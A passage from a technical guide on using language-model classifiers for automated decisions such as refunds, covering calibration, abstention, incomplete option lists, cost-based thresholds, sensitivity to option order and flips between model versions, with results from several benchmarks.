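Suppose there is a 90% chance that no option is right, an 8.3% chance that "refund" is right, and a 1.7% chance that one of the others is right. The model then returns 0.083 / 0.1 = 0.83 for "refund", where 0.1 is the chance that any of the options is right. A clear refund request gets the same figure, so the software pays the refund.

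Missing evidence causes a different problem, because one of the options may well be right but the message doesn't show which. A perfectly calibrated model should give each option its usual frequency. If 85% of the company's messages are refund requests, an empty message should get 0.85 for "refund", which is enough to trigger a payment. Calibration therefore doesn't prevent payments made without evidence. On a yes/no question, a probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is none.

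The "confidence" that some models return adds nothing, since the software computes it from the same probabilities. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) worked out the formula for four open models, including a small version of Clef:

confidence = 1 + [p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K] / ln K

This is one minus the normalised entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. It matched all 600 predictions to within the computer's rounding error. For the refund example it gives 0.59, while Jev's formula, which rescales the top probability, gives 0.77. Both measure how concentrated the probability is within the list, so they cannot be used to tell whether the list is incomplete.

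Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, found signs that Jev's training leaves some of this information hidden in its answers. He wrote true/false questions whose exact probabilities were known by construction. He could explain the pattern in Jev's errors by assuming a third value, "unknown", which the reply leaves out. Estimating that value and correcting for it raised the median of his accuracy score for Choice answers from 0.771 to 0.978. He inferred this explanation from the pattern of errors and did not observe how the model works.

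Asking a separate yes/no question about each option removes the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, so they can all be low at once. Rescaling them to sum to 1 brings the constraint back. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with four possible diagnoses whose yes-probabilities are 0.84, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. Rescaling gives the first 0.84 / 0.90 = 0.93. If all four were a tenth as large, the result would still be 0.93, so a developer who rescales should also keep the original total.

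### Deleting the deciding fact

To test how the system responds to missing evidence, the tester takes messages that the system handles correctly and deletes the passage that decides the answer. People then confirm that at least two options remain plausible. As a control, the tester deletes an irrelevant passage of similar length from the original messages. The system should stop acting after the first deletion and act as before after the second. If it abstains after both, it is reacting to the shorter text.

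One test of this kind is SQuAD 2.0 (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), a reading test that added questions that look answerable from a passage but are not. According to the review *Commit or Abstain?*, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covered twenty datasets and found that training a model to reason can make it worse at abstaining. Reasoning may therefore not help in every case, even though it helped models reject outdated summaries in the tests by Yang and colleagues. One proposed cause is the way developers grade models. If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, a model can only gain by guessing.

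The evidence on decision models is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* cites *Beyond Answer Confidence* (Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink, 2026) as finding that Jev's confidence can stay high even when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer. In the bias tests by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, however, Jev almost always chose "Can't answer" on the ambiguous questions, and that option was part of a well-known benchmark.

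Jev used a general option to abstain far less often. Yang and colleagues let it hand a question to a stronger model if the state did not settle the answer, and told it to do so when unsure. Jev did this for 1.6% of 738 real tasks, or about 12, and only 3 of those were among the 40 it had answered wrongly. So about nine of the handoffs were unnecessary, and 37 errors were not handed over. Many of the tasks needed several steps of reasoning, so missing evidence was not the only difficulty, but the result shows that adding such an option does not mean a model will use it.

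### Removing the right option in SO-Arena

*SO-Arena* tests for missing answers with 597 items, each shown once with its full list and once without the correct option. The model also estimates the probability that the list includes a correct option, p(inc), usually by answering a yes/no question. The probability that no option is correct is then

p_null = 1 − p(inc)

A useful model gives a higher p_null to the incomplete lists. *SO-Arena* measures this with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here the AUC is the chance that a randomly picked incomplete copy gets a higher p_null than a randomly picked complete one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, so the benchmark rescales the result into *null discrimination*:

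N = 2 × AUC − 1

N is 0 for guessing and 1 if every incomplete copy scores higher than every complete one. An N of 0.8 corresponds to an AUC of 0.9.

The AUC compares copies of different items as well as the two copies of each item. Suppose that removing the right option raises p_null from 0.1 to 0.3 for one message and from 0.4 to 0.6 for another. The model reacted correctly both times, but the first message's incomplete copy (0.3) scores lower than the second's complete copy (0.4). Only three of the four comparisons succeed, so the AUC is 0.75 and N is 0.5. This penalty is fair if the developer wants one abstention threshold for all messages, because no threshold separates the two complete copies from the two incomplete ones.

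*SO-Arena* combines N with S, a measure of how often the model keeps its answer when the options are reordered, which is also 0 at chance and 1 at best:

R = √(S × N)

R is zero if either measure is at or below chance. A model with S = 0.9 and N = 0.4 has an R of 0.6. If N falls to 0.1, R falls to 0.3, even if reordering the options rarely changes the model's choices.

Among the 18 models tested, N ranged from near chance to about 0.8 and followed general performance only loosely. *SO-Arena* fitted a trend line to 16 of the models. A band that covers 90% of them extends 0.18 above and below the line for N, compared with 0.07 for order stability. A developer can therefore estimate a model's order stability fairly well from its general score, but has to measure N directly.

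The performance and reliability rankings therefore differ. GLiDE and KnowLine-31B tied for the highest performance score, but the most reliable models were JevAny-27B and Jev 1.14, which ranked eighth and sixth in performance. Those two and Kev-27B each had a clearly higher N than any of the four best-performing models. Size does not explain the differences either. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, but some models with 4 billion parameters beat others with 9 or 27 billion.

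Two models have an advantage in these scores. Jeva-4B processes each option separately, so its order stability is 1 by design. StartLux Instant has its own output for "no correct option", and *SO-Arena* used that output instead of the yes/no question because it worked better.

N also doesn't show whether a model will abstain in ordinary use. Jev had one of the higher N values when *SO-Arena* asked it directly, but it almost never chose the hand-off option that Yang and colleagues offered.

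### Missing legal authority

*Commit or Abstain?* tests what happens when "none" is an option. It uses CaseHOLD, a dataset of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model must pick that case's holding (the legal point it decided) from five candidates. The study added a sixth option, that none of the five was correct. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, or 31%, it replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made "none" the correct answer. The other 3,644 items kept the correct holding.

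The *wrong-pick rate* is the share of the 1,670 items in which a model chose a holding anyway. The *false-abstention rate* is the share of the 3,644 items in which it chose "none" although the correct holding was an option. The table gives both rates as percentages for the four decision models and four of the six language models, along with accuracy on the original five-option task.

| Model | Original accuracy | Wrong picks | False abstentions |
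|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 78.3 | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| d1-ultra | 84.9 | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| pplx-decider | 88.1 | 56.5 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 72.2 | 60.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2 | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 74.6 | 61.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.6 | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 75.2 | 81.1 | 2.6 |

On the original task, pplx-decider and Gemini perform equally well, but pplx-decider picks a wrong holding much more often when the right one is missing. Jev makes the fewest wrong picks, partly because it chooses "none" so often. A low rate of wrong picks proves little on its own. Before it was trained for the task in the study, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, picked wrongly in only 21.8% of cases, but it also abstained on 58.1% of the items that had a correct holding.

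A decision model's probabilities can contain information that its top answer doesn't show. The AUC for pplx-decider's probability of "none" was 0.887, the highest of the four decision models, although its top answer was often a wrong holding. A developer can make the model more cautious by having it abstain whenever the probability of "none" reaches a set threshold, even if another option is more probable. With the threshold set for a false-abstention rate of 4.2%, pplx-decider recognised 57.7% of the incomplete lists, while Gemini recognised 62.2% at the same rate.

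Asking a language model to state its confidence worked less well. In a trial with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna picked a holding in 60% of the cases where none was correct, and its average stated confidence in those wrong picks was 91%. Abstaining when stated confidence was below 90% removed many of these wrong picks, but a developer would need labelled cases to find that threshold.

The study tests missing answers only by replacing the right answer with a plausible substitute. In practice, a case may also have been overruled or may not exist. The language models' prompt always listed "none" last, so its position could partly explain why they tended not to choose it.

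### Missing diagnoses

Du and colleagues tested how models handle missing answers, using 2,382 medical questions from four datasets. They replaced the correct answer, such as a diagnosis or treatment, with "none of the above" and left the other options unchanged. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. The table gives the results for five of them, in percent. The last column covers only the questions the model answered correctly before the change.

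| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with "none" correct | The same, on questions first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 77.7 | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| D3-27B | 82.5 | 67.0 | 70.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.3 | 65.9 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.6 | 68.4 | 72.8 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 72.1 | 51.1 | 54.8 |

In cases where Jev chose the right diagnosis from the list, it picked a wrong one 29% of the time once the right one was removed. D3-27B had the highest overall accuracy of the 23 models and was the most consistent when the format changed, but it did no better on this test.

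Since "none" was always correct in this experiment, a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. To measure needless abstentions, the researchers ran a second experiment that kept all the original options, including the correct one, and added "abstain". Jev chose "abstain" for about 4.5% of 2,501 questions, and its accuracy on the rest was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher than its original accuracy on the full set. If Jev 1.13 had abstained only on questions it would have got wrong, its accuracy would have risen by about 3.5 points, from 74.9% to 78.4%. The smaller gain implies that it would have answered many of the skipped questions correctly.

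The extra option also changed some of the answers the models still gave. On the questions Jev answered, it was 0.1 to 0.3 points less accurate than on the same questions without the option. StartLux-27B lost 1.5 points on the questions it answered, which more than cancelled the benefit of abstaining. Kev-4B gained 4.1 points overall but withheld almost a quarter of its decisions. It was also one of the two models whose accuracy rose when "none of the above" was correct, so it may tend to choose any option that avoids an answer.

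### Sending cases from another domain

Before an out-of-domain test, the developer has to write down which messages the system is meant to handle. The refund system might cover messages in English from private customers about their own subscriptions. The test set should then include messages that are clearly outside that scope, such as recipes, and others that are close to the boundary, such as a business customer disputing a contract worth £40,000. Messages near the boundary are more dangerous because the label "refund" fits their wording and the model can assign it with very high confidence.

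A developer can build near-boundary cases from existing data by leaving out some categories. For one part of its benchmark, *SO-Arena* used a catalogue of 50 banking services and 40 customer requests, 11 of which fell outside the catalogue. In the support system, the developer could test the model on old messages that staff forwarded to the legal or sales department.

A probability threshold may keep some unfamiliar cases from triggering an action. Du and colleagues included a dataset of fetal heart monitoring measurements, on which Jev was right only 21% to 28% of the time, compared with 53.5% for always giving the most common label. When they used rescaled yes/no answers and kept only decisions with a probability of at least 0.90, none from this dataset remained. But Jev's training may have included such data, so the poor accuracy could reflect difficulty as much as unfamiliarity.

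Yang and colleagues show that a threshold can fail on a new kind of case. They set thresholds on two sources of tasks so that about 15% of cases would go to a stronger model, then applied them to a third source. For two sizes of Kev, the share sent on ranged from 9% to 32%. For another model, JevK5-4B, the threshold sent on no cases from a set of medical yes/no questions and missed 98% of the errors. With only two options, the top probability is at least 0.5, so a threshold below 0.5 never sends a case on.

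They also trained the models to use the hand-off option, by marking the training questions that a similar model had answered wrongly. After training, the hand-off rate was steadier, and the models handed off 6% to 25% of cases from an unseen source. The trained option caught 71% of JevK5-4B's errors on the medical questions, but at most 9% of the errors caused by outdated summaries, because the models had learned to recognise hard questions rather than false information in the input.

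### What each remedy costs

**A "none of these" option** is the easiest to add, but how much harm it does depends on how often the right option is missing. Suppose it is missing for 20 of every 1,000 support messages (2%), rather than 31% as in *Commit or Abstain?*. If the models kept the error rates from that study, they would produce the following numbers of abstentions.

| Model | Missing options recognised (of 20) | Needless abstentions (of 980) |
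|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 14 | 257 |
| d1-ultra | 12 | 93 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12 | 41 |
| pplx-decider | 9 | 18 |

With Jev, staff would read 257 messages needlessly to catch 14. Support messages are easier to classify than legal holdings, so the real figures should be lower, but the developer has to measure them with a realistic share of incomplete lists.

The new option also changes the odds among the others, so the developer must set the refund threshold again. The option needs its own definition, such as "The message asks for something that no other option covers", and should be separate from "no action", which means that the message needs no response. The developer should add another option, "not enough information to decide", for missing evidence. If a customer writes only "I'm writing about my last payment", one of the listed options may be right, but the message is too vague to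 determine which, so the software should ask for details.

**A separate question** leaves the original list unchanged. The developer can ask "Does the message say what the customer wants done?" and let the software pay only if the answer is yes. The software should send the two questions in separate requests so that they don't influence each other in a model like Clef.

The answer needs its own threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses similar yes/no questions to get a language model's assessment of its own knowledge, and notes that the results aren't probabilities of being correct until someone recalibrates them on labelled cases. Such questions can also fail badly. When Yang and colleagues asked whether a summary matched its log, Jev rejected 62% of the outdated summaries and 9% of the correct ones. Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an open model without further training, rejected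 98% of both.

**An out-of-domain filter** checks each message before it reaches the decision model. It can be another yes/no question, such as "Is this a private customer writing about a subscription with us?", or a program that measures how much the message resembles past ones. The developer can set the threshold so that the filter rejects, say, 1% of ordinary messages, then test how many out-of-domain messages still get through. If customers start writing about a new product, a filter based on similarity will reject more ordinary messages, because the new ones won't resemble those from the past.

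A second model can also serve as a check. *Commit or Abstain?* accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed. On 3,720 items, this reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4%, but needless reviews (items sent to a person although the correct holding was on the list) rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation counts as ten times as bad as a needless review, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of all items to a person.

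These remedies address different situations, so a system may need several of them, and their needless abstentions add up. Three checks that each stop 3% of ordinary messages would together stop up to 9%, or 8.7% if they act independently. The developer should therefore run ordinary messages through the complete system and count how many still lead to the right action without a person's help.

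## What it means when an irrelevant change crosses the threshold

A shift in probability changes what the software does only if it moves the case across the threshold. How much the crossing matters depends on how the developer chose the threshold and what the probability means.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrongful refund costs the company 80, because it rarely gets the money back. A wrongly withheld refund costs it 20, because the customer complains and someone has to deal with the message again. If p is the probability that a refund is right, paying has an expected cost of 80 × (1 − p) and not paying has an expected cost of 20 × p. The software should choose whichever costs less. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general rule, which for costless correct actions is:

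act if p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

C_FP is the cost of a false positive (a wrongful refund), and C_FN is the cost of a false negative (a wrongly withheld refund). The refund threshold is C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) = 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 8 and 2 would give the same threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if both mistakes cost the same. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this common default is most likely not the best choice.

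The costs can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank decides whether to approve card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. The bank should therefore approve a $100 payment if the probability that it is legitimate is at least 0.85, but a $1,000 payment only if that probability is at least 0.96. Likewise, the refund system needs a higher threshold for larger amounts if wrongly refunding them costs more.

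### Calibration is an average

The cost formula assumes that the model is calibrated, so that when it gives a refund a probability of 0.80, the refund is right 80% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The tester groups answers with similar probabilities and, for each group, finds the gap between the average probability and the share of correct answers. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

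A model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. When Deußer and colleagues pooled 279,925 of Jev's Choice answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.028. But when one request contained many yes/no questions about mostly rare labels, Jev gave yes an average probability of 0.209, though yes was correct only 4.1% of the time. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured an ECE of 0.034 for Jev on spotting harmful prompts and 0.29 on judging whether scientific documents were relevant to a query. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports that even within that specialty, Jev's probabilities were close to the observed frequencies on exam questions but too high on patient descriptions, of which there were only 52.

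Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, its output can change a lot in single cases. In this invented example, the developer sends the model 200 messages under two wordings of the question.

| Messages | Probability, wording A | Probability, wording B | Messages for which a refund is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 45 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 40 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 40 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 35 |

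Under either wording, the model gives 100 messages a score of 0.85, and a refund is right for 85 of them. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.75, and a refund is right for 75 of them. Both wordings are perfectly calibrated, and both lead to 100 refunds, 15 of them wrong. But the two wordings don't give the higher score to the same messages, and for half of the 200 customers, whether they get a refund depends on the wording.

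Messoudi and Mansar prove an identity that helps explain this. They state it for filters that let content through, but for the refund system it becomes:

share of payments that are wrong = average of (1 − p) + average overconfidence

The average probability and average overconfidence cover only the messages that the software pays. Overconfidence here means the model's probability minus the true frequency at that probability. If paid messages have an average probability of 0.93 and the model is calibrated, 7% of the payments are wrong. If the model is overconfident by 0.05 on average, 12% are wrong. The identity determines the share of payments that are wrong, but not which customers receive the wrong payments.

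Jev's averages were similarly steady when *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* added one option to the list of options. Accuracy was 85.5% before the addition and between 85.3% and 86.1% after it. Calibration also barely changed, although the odds in individual cases shifted.

### The margin to the threshold

Log-odds show how far a case is from the threshold. A shift of 0.5 nats multiplies or divides the odds by 1.65, wherever the case starts. At a probability of 0.83, the odds in favour of "refund" are 4.88 to 1. Dividing them by 1.65 gives 2.96 to 1, a probability of about 0.75, and the software no longer pays. The *margin* of a case is its distance from the threshold τ in log-odds:

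margin = |ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[τ / (1 − τ)]|

For a probability of 0.83 and a threshold of 0.8, the margin in log-odds is 1.59 − 1.39 = 0.20 nats. A shift changes the action if it is towards the threshold and larger than the margin. The table shows which cases a shift of a given size can move across the threshold.

| Size of shift (nats) | Cases that can cross a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
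| 0.3 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 to 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 to 0.92 |

Adding one ordinary wrong option moved Jev's log-odds by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 nats, so a similar change could move a refund at 0.83 across the threshold.

The number of actions that change depends on how many cases lie in the band. Suppose two companies each classify 10,000 messages, and a new wording lowers every message's log-odds by 0.5 nats. If 2% of the first company's messages have probabilities between 0.80 and 0.87, the new wording stops 200 payments there. If 15% of the second company's messages do, it stops 1,500. Doubling the shift to 1 nat at the first company would stop only 500 payments if 5% of its messages lay between 0.80 and 0.92. The average shift can also be zero while many actions change, if some cases move up and others move down.

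Joy reordered the options for Laya and measured how far the probabilities moved and how often the chosen label changed. The average distance between the old and new probabilities was largest on the CLINC150 dataset, at 0.554, and smallest on MASSIVE, at 0.450. But the label changed in 76.7% of comparisons on MASSIVE and only 61.7% on CLINC150. These figures come from just 30 texts per dataset, each tested in four new orders.

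To predict how many actions will change, a developer therefore needs a representative sample of real messages. A test set of clear requests contains few cases near 0.8, so hardly any actions will change, however large the shift in scores.

### Threshold sweeps

In a *threshold sweep*, the tester saves the probability of every case under both presentations, then recalculates the actions for a range of thresholds without calling the model again. An invented sweep over 1,000 messages might produce these results.

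| Threshold | Payments, original order | Payments, new order | Changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 430 | 424 | 14 |
| 0.70 | 405 | 398 | 21 |
| 0.80 | 370 | 352 | 46 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 296 | 12 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the number of payments falls by only 18, but 46 actions change, because 32 payments stop and 14 new ones start. Many messages evidently have probabilities close to 0.80. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would avoid 34 of the changes, but it would also withhold 70 refunds that the system would pay under the original order. If those messages have an average probability of 0.85, not paying costs an average of 17 per message and paying costs 12, so withholding the refunds would cost the company about 350 more. The developer should set the threshold according to the costs and use the sweep to measure how sensitive the system is there, not to find the threshold where the fewest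 actions change.

If the cases are labelled, a sweep also shows whether the threshold suits the task. Deußer and colleagues chose thresholds on 1,000 labelled examples and applied them to new ones. This raised Jev's F1 score for detecting unfair clauses in terms of service from 0.499 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.748. It didn't help detect void clauses in German consumer contracts, because Jev separated void clauses from valid ones too poorly for any threshold to fix. A tuned threshold can also do worse on new cases than on the ones used to choose it. Tuning lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score for detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's rules from 0.743 to 0.726.

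Messoudi and Mansar tested a stricter method called Learn Then Test. The developer sets a limit on the share of wrong actions and accepts a threshold only if so few mistakes in the labelled cases would be unlikely with a higher share. Suppose the limit is 10% and the software makes 20 payments in the labelled sample, all correct. If 10% of payments were wrong, the chance of seeing no mistakes would still be 0.9²⁰, or 12%. The study required this chance to be at most 10%, so the method would reject the threshold. With 22 payments, all correct, it would accept the threshold.

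On six datasets, simpler ways of choosing the threshold exceeded the limit in about half of the settings, compared with 7.8% for Learn Then Test. The Learn Then Test guarantee applies to new cases from the same population as the labelled ones, scored in the same way. If the developer reorders the options afterwards, the scores change and the guarantee no longer applies.

### The argument from a crossing

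When a refund request scores 0.83 with the options in one order and 0.75 in another, the software pays in one case and not in the other. The argument that something has gone wrong has three premises:

1. The action should depend only on the evidence and on what is at stake.
2. Neither the evidence nor the stakes changed.
3. The action changed.

The presentation therefore determined the action in this case. To support that conclusion, the tester has to have people confirm that both versions have the same right answer. The tester also has to repeat identical requests, because the action could have changed by chance. The customer's message still contributed to the decision by bringing the probability close to the threshold of 0.8, where the order of the options could change the action.

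The company's own cost formula prescribes a single action for any probability other than exactly 0.8. If the evidence supports one such probability, at least one of the two presentations led to the wrong action by that standard.

But a crossing does not show that the model is inaccurate on average, because the change can make some answers wrong and others right, with little net effect on accuracy, as happened in the reordering tests by Song and colleagues. It also does not show that stable cases are right, since many of the answers that stayed the same in every order in those tests were wrong. Finally, it does not show which of the two presentations gave the better answer.

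### If both actions cost about the same

A developer could object that crossings hardly matter, because the two actions cost nearly the same near the threshold. If the true probability is 0.83, paying has an expected cost of 0.17 × 80 = 13.6 and not paying has an expected cost of 0.83 × 20 = 16.6, so the wrong choice adds only 3. In general, the wrong choice adds 100 × |p − 0.8|, which shrinks to zero at the threshold. In the example with 200 messages, a refund is right for 80% of the customers whose payment depends on the wording, so the company's average cost is the same whichever wording it uses.

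The objection is sound for a company that knows the true probabilities and cares only about its average costs. But the test produced two probabilities, 0.83 and 0.75, and doesn't show which is right, if either is. If refunds are right in only 55% of such cases, paying the refund costs 36 on average and not paying it costs 11. Jev had an ECE of 0.29 on one of Messoudi and Mansar's datasets, so an error of that size is plausible on an unfamiliar task.

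Near the threshold, the two actions have similar expected costs, and both are high. The better action has an expected cost of 16 at a probability of 0.80, compared with 4 at 0.95. If a staff member can classify any message correctly at a cost of 5, review costs less than either automatic action at any probability between 0.25 and 0.94. When nobody is available, Messoudi and Mansar have the software take the more cautious action, such as blocking a suspicious prompt.

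**Irreversible actions.** The company can still pay a withheld refund tomorrow, but it may be unable to restore an account that its software has deleted. A developer can include this in the cost of a false positive, but often has to guess the amount. If a wrongful deletion costs between 80 and 980 and a needless delay costs 20, the right threshold lies between 0.80 and 0.98. At a probability of 0.83 and the higher cost, deleting has an expected cost of 166.6 and waiting 16.6, so the two options are much further apart than they seemed.

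An irrelevant change that crosses the threshold can lead to unequal treatment. Suppose two customers report the same double charge, but the model is given the options in a different order for each, and only one customer gets a refund. The company's average costs may be the same either way, but the other customer has good reason to complain, because no fact about the case explains the difference. This can happen even when the model is far from undecided. In one of the bias questions that Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave to Laya, it chose option A with a probability of 0.83 when A was "poor people" and 0.84 when A was "rich people", so a threshold of 0.8 would have accepted both answers. In that test, 88% of Laya's flips went from one named group to the other.

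The calculation of average costs assumes that shifts help and harm the company about equally often, which is false if someone who benefits from the action can choose the wording. Suppose customers discover a phrase that raises the log-odds of "refund" by 0.5 nats without adding any facts. The company now pays every claim that used to score between 0.71 and 0.80, and no customer has a reason to use a phrase that lowers the score. A customer can also keep trying new wordings. If each one independently has a 10% chance of moving the claim above the threshold, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 88%.

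### If people are inconsistent too

Staff also make different decisions on the same evidence. The students who labelled DelegationBench gave a paraphrase the same decision as its original 83.3% of the time. If a company's staff change their decisions more often than the model does on the same messages, using the model instead could make refunds more consistent.

That is a reason to prefer the model to the staff, but the order of a list is still not a good reason to refuse a refund. The comparison also has to cover the kinds of mistakes as well as the number of changes, because different employees tend to make different mistakes, while a single model can apply the same bias to every message. The company can also do much more about the model's inconsistency. For a fraction of a cent, it can send the model the same message with the list in several orders, and pass the case to a person if the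 actions differ. It cannot ask an employee to judge the same message afresh eight times.

### If the case is ambiguous

Some crossings may occur because the evidence is unclear. Khan and Logesh L note that some flips are unavoidable on ambiguous questions, so they compare models only on identical questions.

Ambiguity can put a message near the threshold, but it doesn't justify letting the order of the options change the action. If a message could equally be a refund request or a question about a charge, the model should give similar probabilities whatever the order. The company can then apply one rule to all such messages, such as asking the customer what they want. If people also disagree about the right option, the definitions may need work, and the tester should remove the message from the sameness test until they agree.

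### Models that apply a threshold themselves

A developer could tell a language model to choose "refund" only if it is at least 80% sure, instead of comparing a probability with 0.8 in code. Several studies have tested whether models follow such instructions.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions and let them abstain. The models abstained more often when they had been less confident in their original answers. The researchers also directly changed the internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained less often when they raised the signal and more often when they lowered it.

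When the instructions named a threshold, the models abstained more as it rose, but their cutoff for abstaining didn't match it. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the instructed threshold was 10%. The most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model that followed the instruction would have answered every question.

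The same paper tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. The abstention rate therefore depended much more on whether the prompt offered abstention than on the threshold. The threshold still had little effect when the prompt stated the probability that a proposed answer was right. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the models averaged 0.037.

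More capable models follow a stated threshold more closely. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) posed the same decision in three equivalent ways. For example, a model was told to recommend screening a patient for kidney disease if the probability of disease was at least 20%, told that missing a case was four times as bad as a needless test, or offered a bet that won four points or lost one. Weaker models applied different thresholds to the three versions and often required a higher probability before accepting a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds, but these ranged only from 5% to 33%, so the study does not show how well it would follow a threshold of 80%.

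Smolin and Wilder also found that, for the best models, a single stated probability captured over 90% of what all of a model's responses together could predict about its other answers. A developer who asks such a model for a probability and applies the threshold in code therefore loses little information.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A model that decides for itself when to act can fail in two ways. It may be unable to tell good cases from bad ones, or it may tell them apart but act too readily or too rarely. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separate these failures with signal-detection theory, which researchers also use to study human perception. If H is the share of justified actions that the model takes and F is the share of unjustified ones, then:

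sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose one model pays 60% of the refunds that are due and 5% of those that are not, while another pays 95% and 40%. Both have a sensitivity of 1.90, and both average 77.5% accuracy over the two kinds of case. But the criterion is 0.70 for the first model, which pays less readily, and −0.70 for the second.

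Dong and colleagues found such a pair among real models. In a test of when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma rarely called the tool, while Phi called it in most cases.

For their own benchmark, FLIPACT, the researchers asked 44 open models questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. A rule computed how much each action would help. Of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could estimate well, 18 were too cautious, and so was Jev. In some models, part of the caution came from a bias toward the word "no". The researchers detected this bias by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting.

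Training can also change a model's criterion for acting. Four models trained to imitate versions of themselves with altered internal signals became readier to act, without a significant change in their sensitivity. Accuracy rose for the models that had been too cautious and fell for those that had already been too ready to act.

To interpret a crossing, a tester can check whether the new wording changed how the model ranks the messages. If the wording lowers the log-odds of a refund by 0.5 nats for every message, the ranking stays the same, and lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.71 restores every original action. If it raises some probabilities and lowers others, the ranking can change, and there may be no single threshold that restores them all.

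### Keeping the rule in code

Elkan recommends training a classifier on the data as they are and then computing the best decisions explicitly from its probabilities. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, likewise say that such software needs a model to return a declared option and a number to compare with a threshold. Code applies the threshold the same way to every message. When the cost of a wrongful refund changes, the developer can change one number and leave the prompt alone, since editing the prompt could itself shift the probabilities. The developer can also try different thresholds on saved probabilities, which is impossible if the model returns only its decision.

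*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared applying the threshold in code with asking the models to apply it themselves, using the same questions. When code applied the threshold to recalibrated probabilities, the system answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. When the models had to apply it and were explicitly offered the option to abstain, they answered 7% to 9% at every threshold.

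The code still depends on the probabilities it receives. In the same paper, a threshold calibrated on one set of trivia questions did worse than never answering when applied to another set. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* found more errors among accepted answers from Microsoft's decision model than among those from Clef at a threshold of 0.90. The developer therefore has to recalibrate on labelled cases from the actual task, and a few dozen are not enough. For one model in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a threshold of 0.75 did worse than always abstaining when the researchers calibrated it on 100 labelled questions, but better when they used 200.

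## Changing the model version

Reordering or renaming the options doesn't change the right answer, so it shouldn't change the model's answer either, but developers adopt a new model version hoping that it will answer some cases differently. If the old version sent a refund request to technical support and the new one pays the refund, the change is an improvement. The developer therefore has to check which decisions changed and whether each change was for the better. Overall scores don't show this. For example, Jev 1.13 and 1.14 were almost equally accurate in the reordering tests, but they could have been right about different questions.

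### Lost and gained answers

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term *negative flip* for a case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. A *positive flip* is the reverse. The *negative flip rate* is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of cases. In one test, two image classifiers had the same design and training data but different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other would lose the right answer on 5.2% of the images and gain it on as many others.

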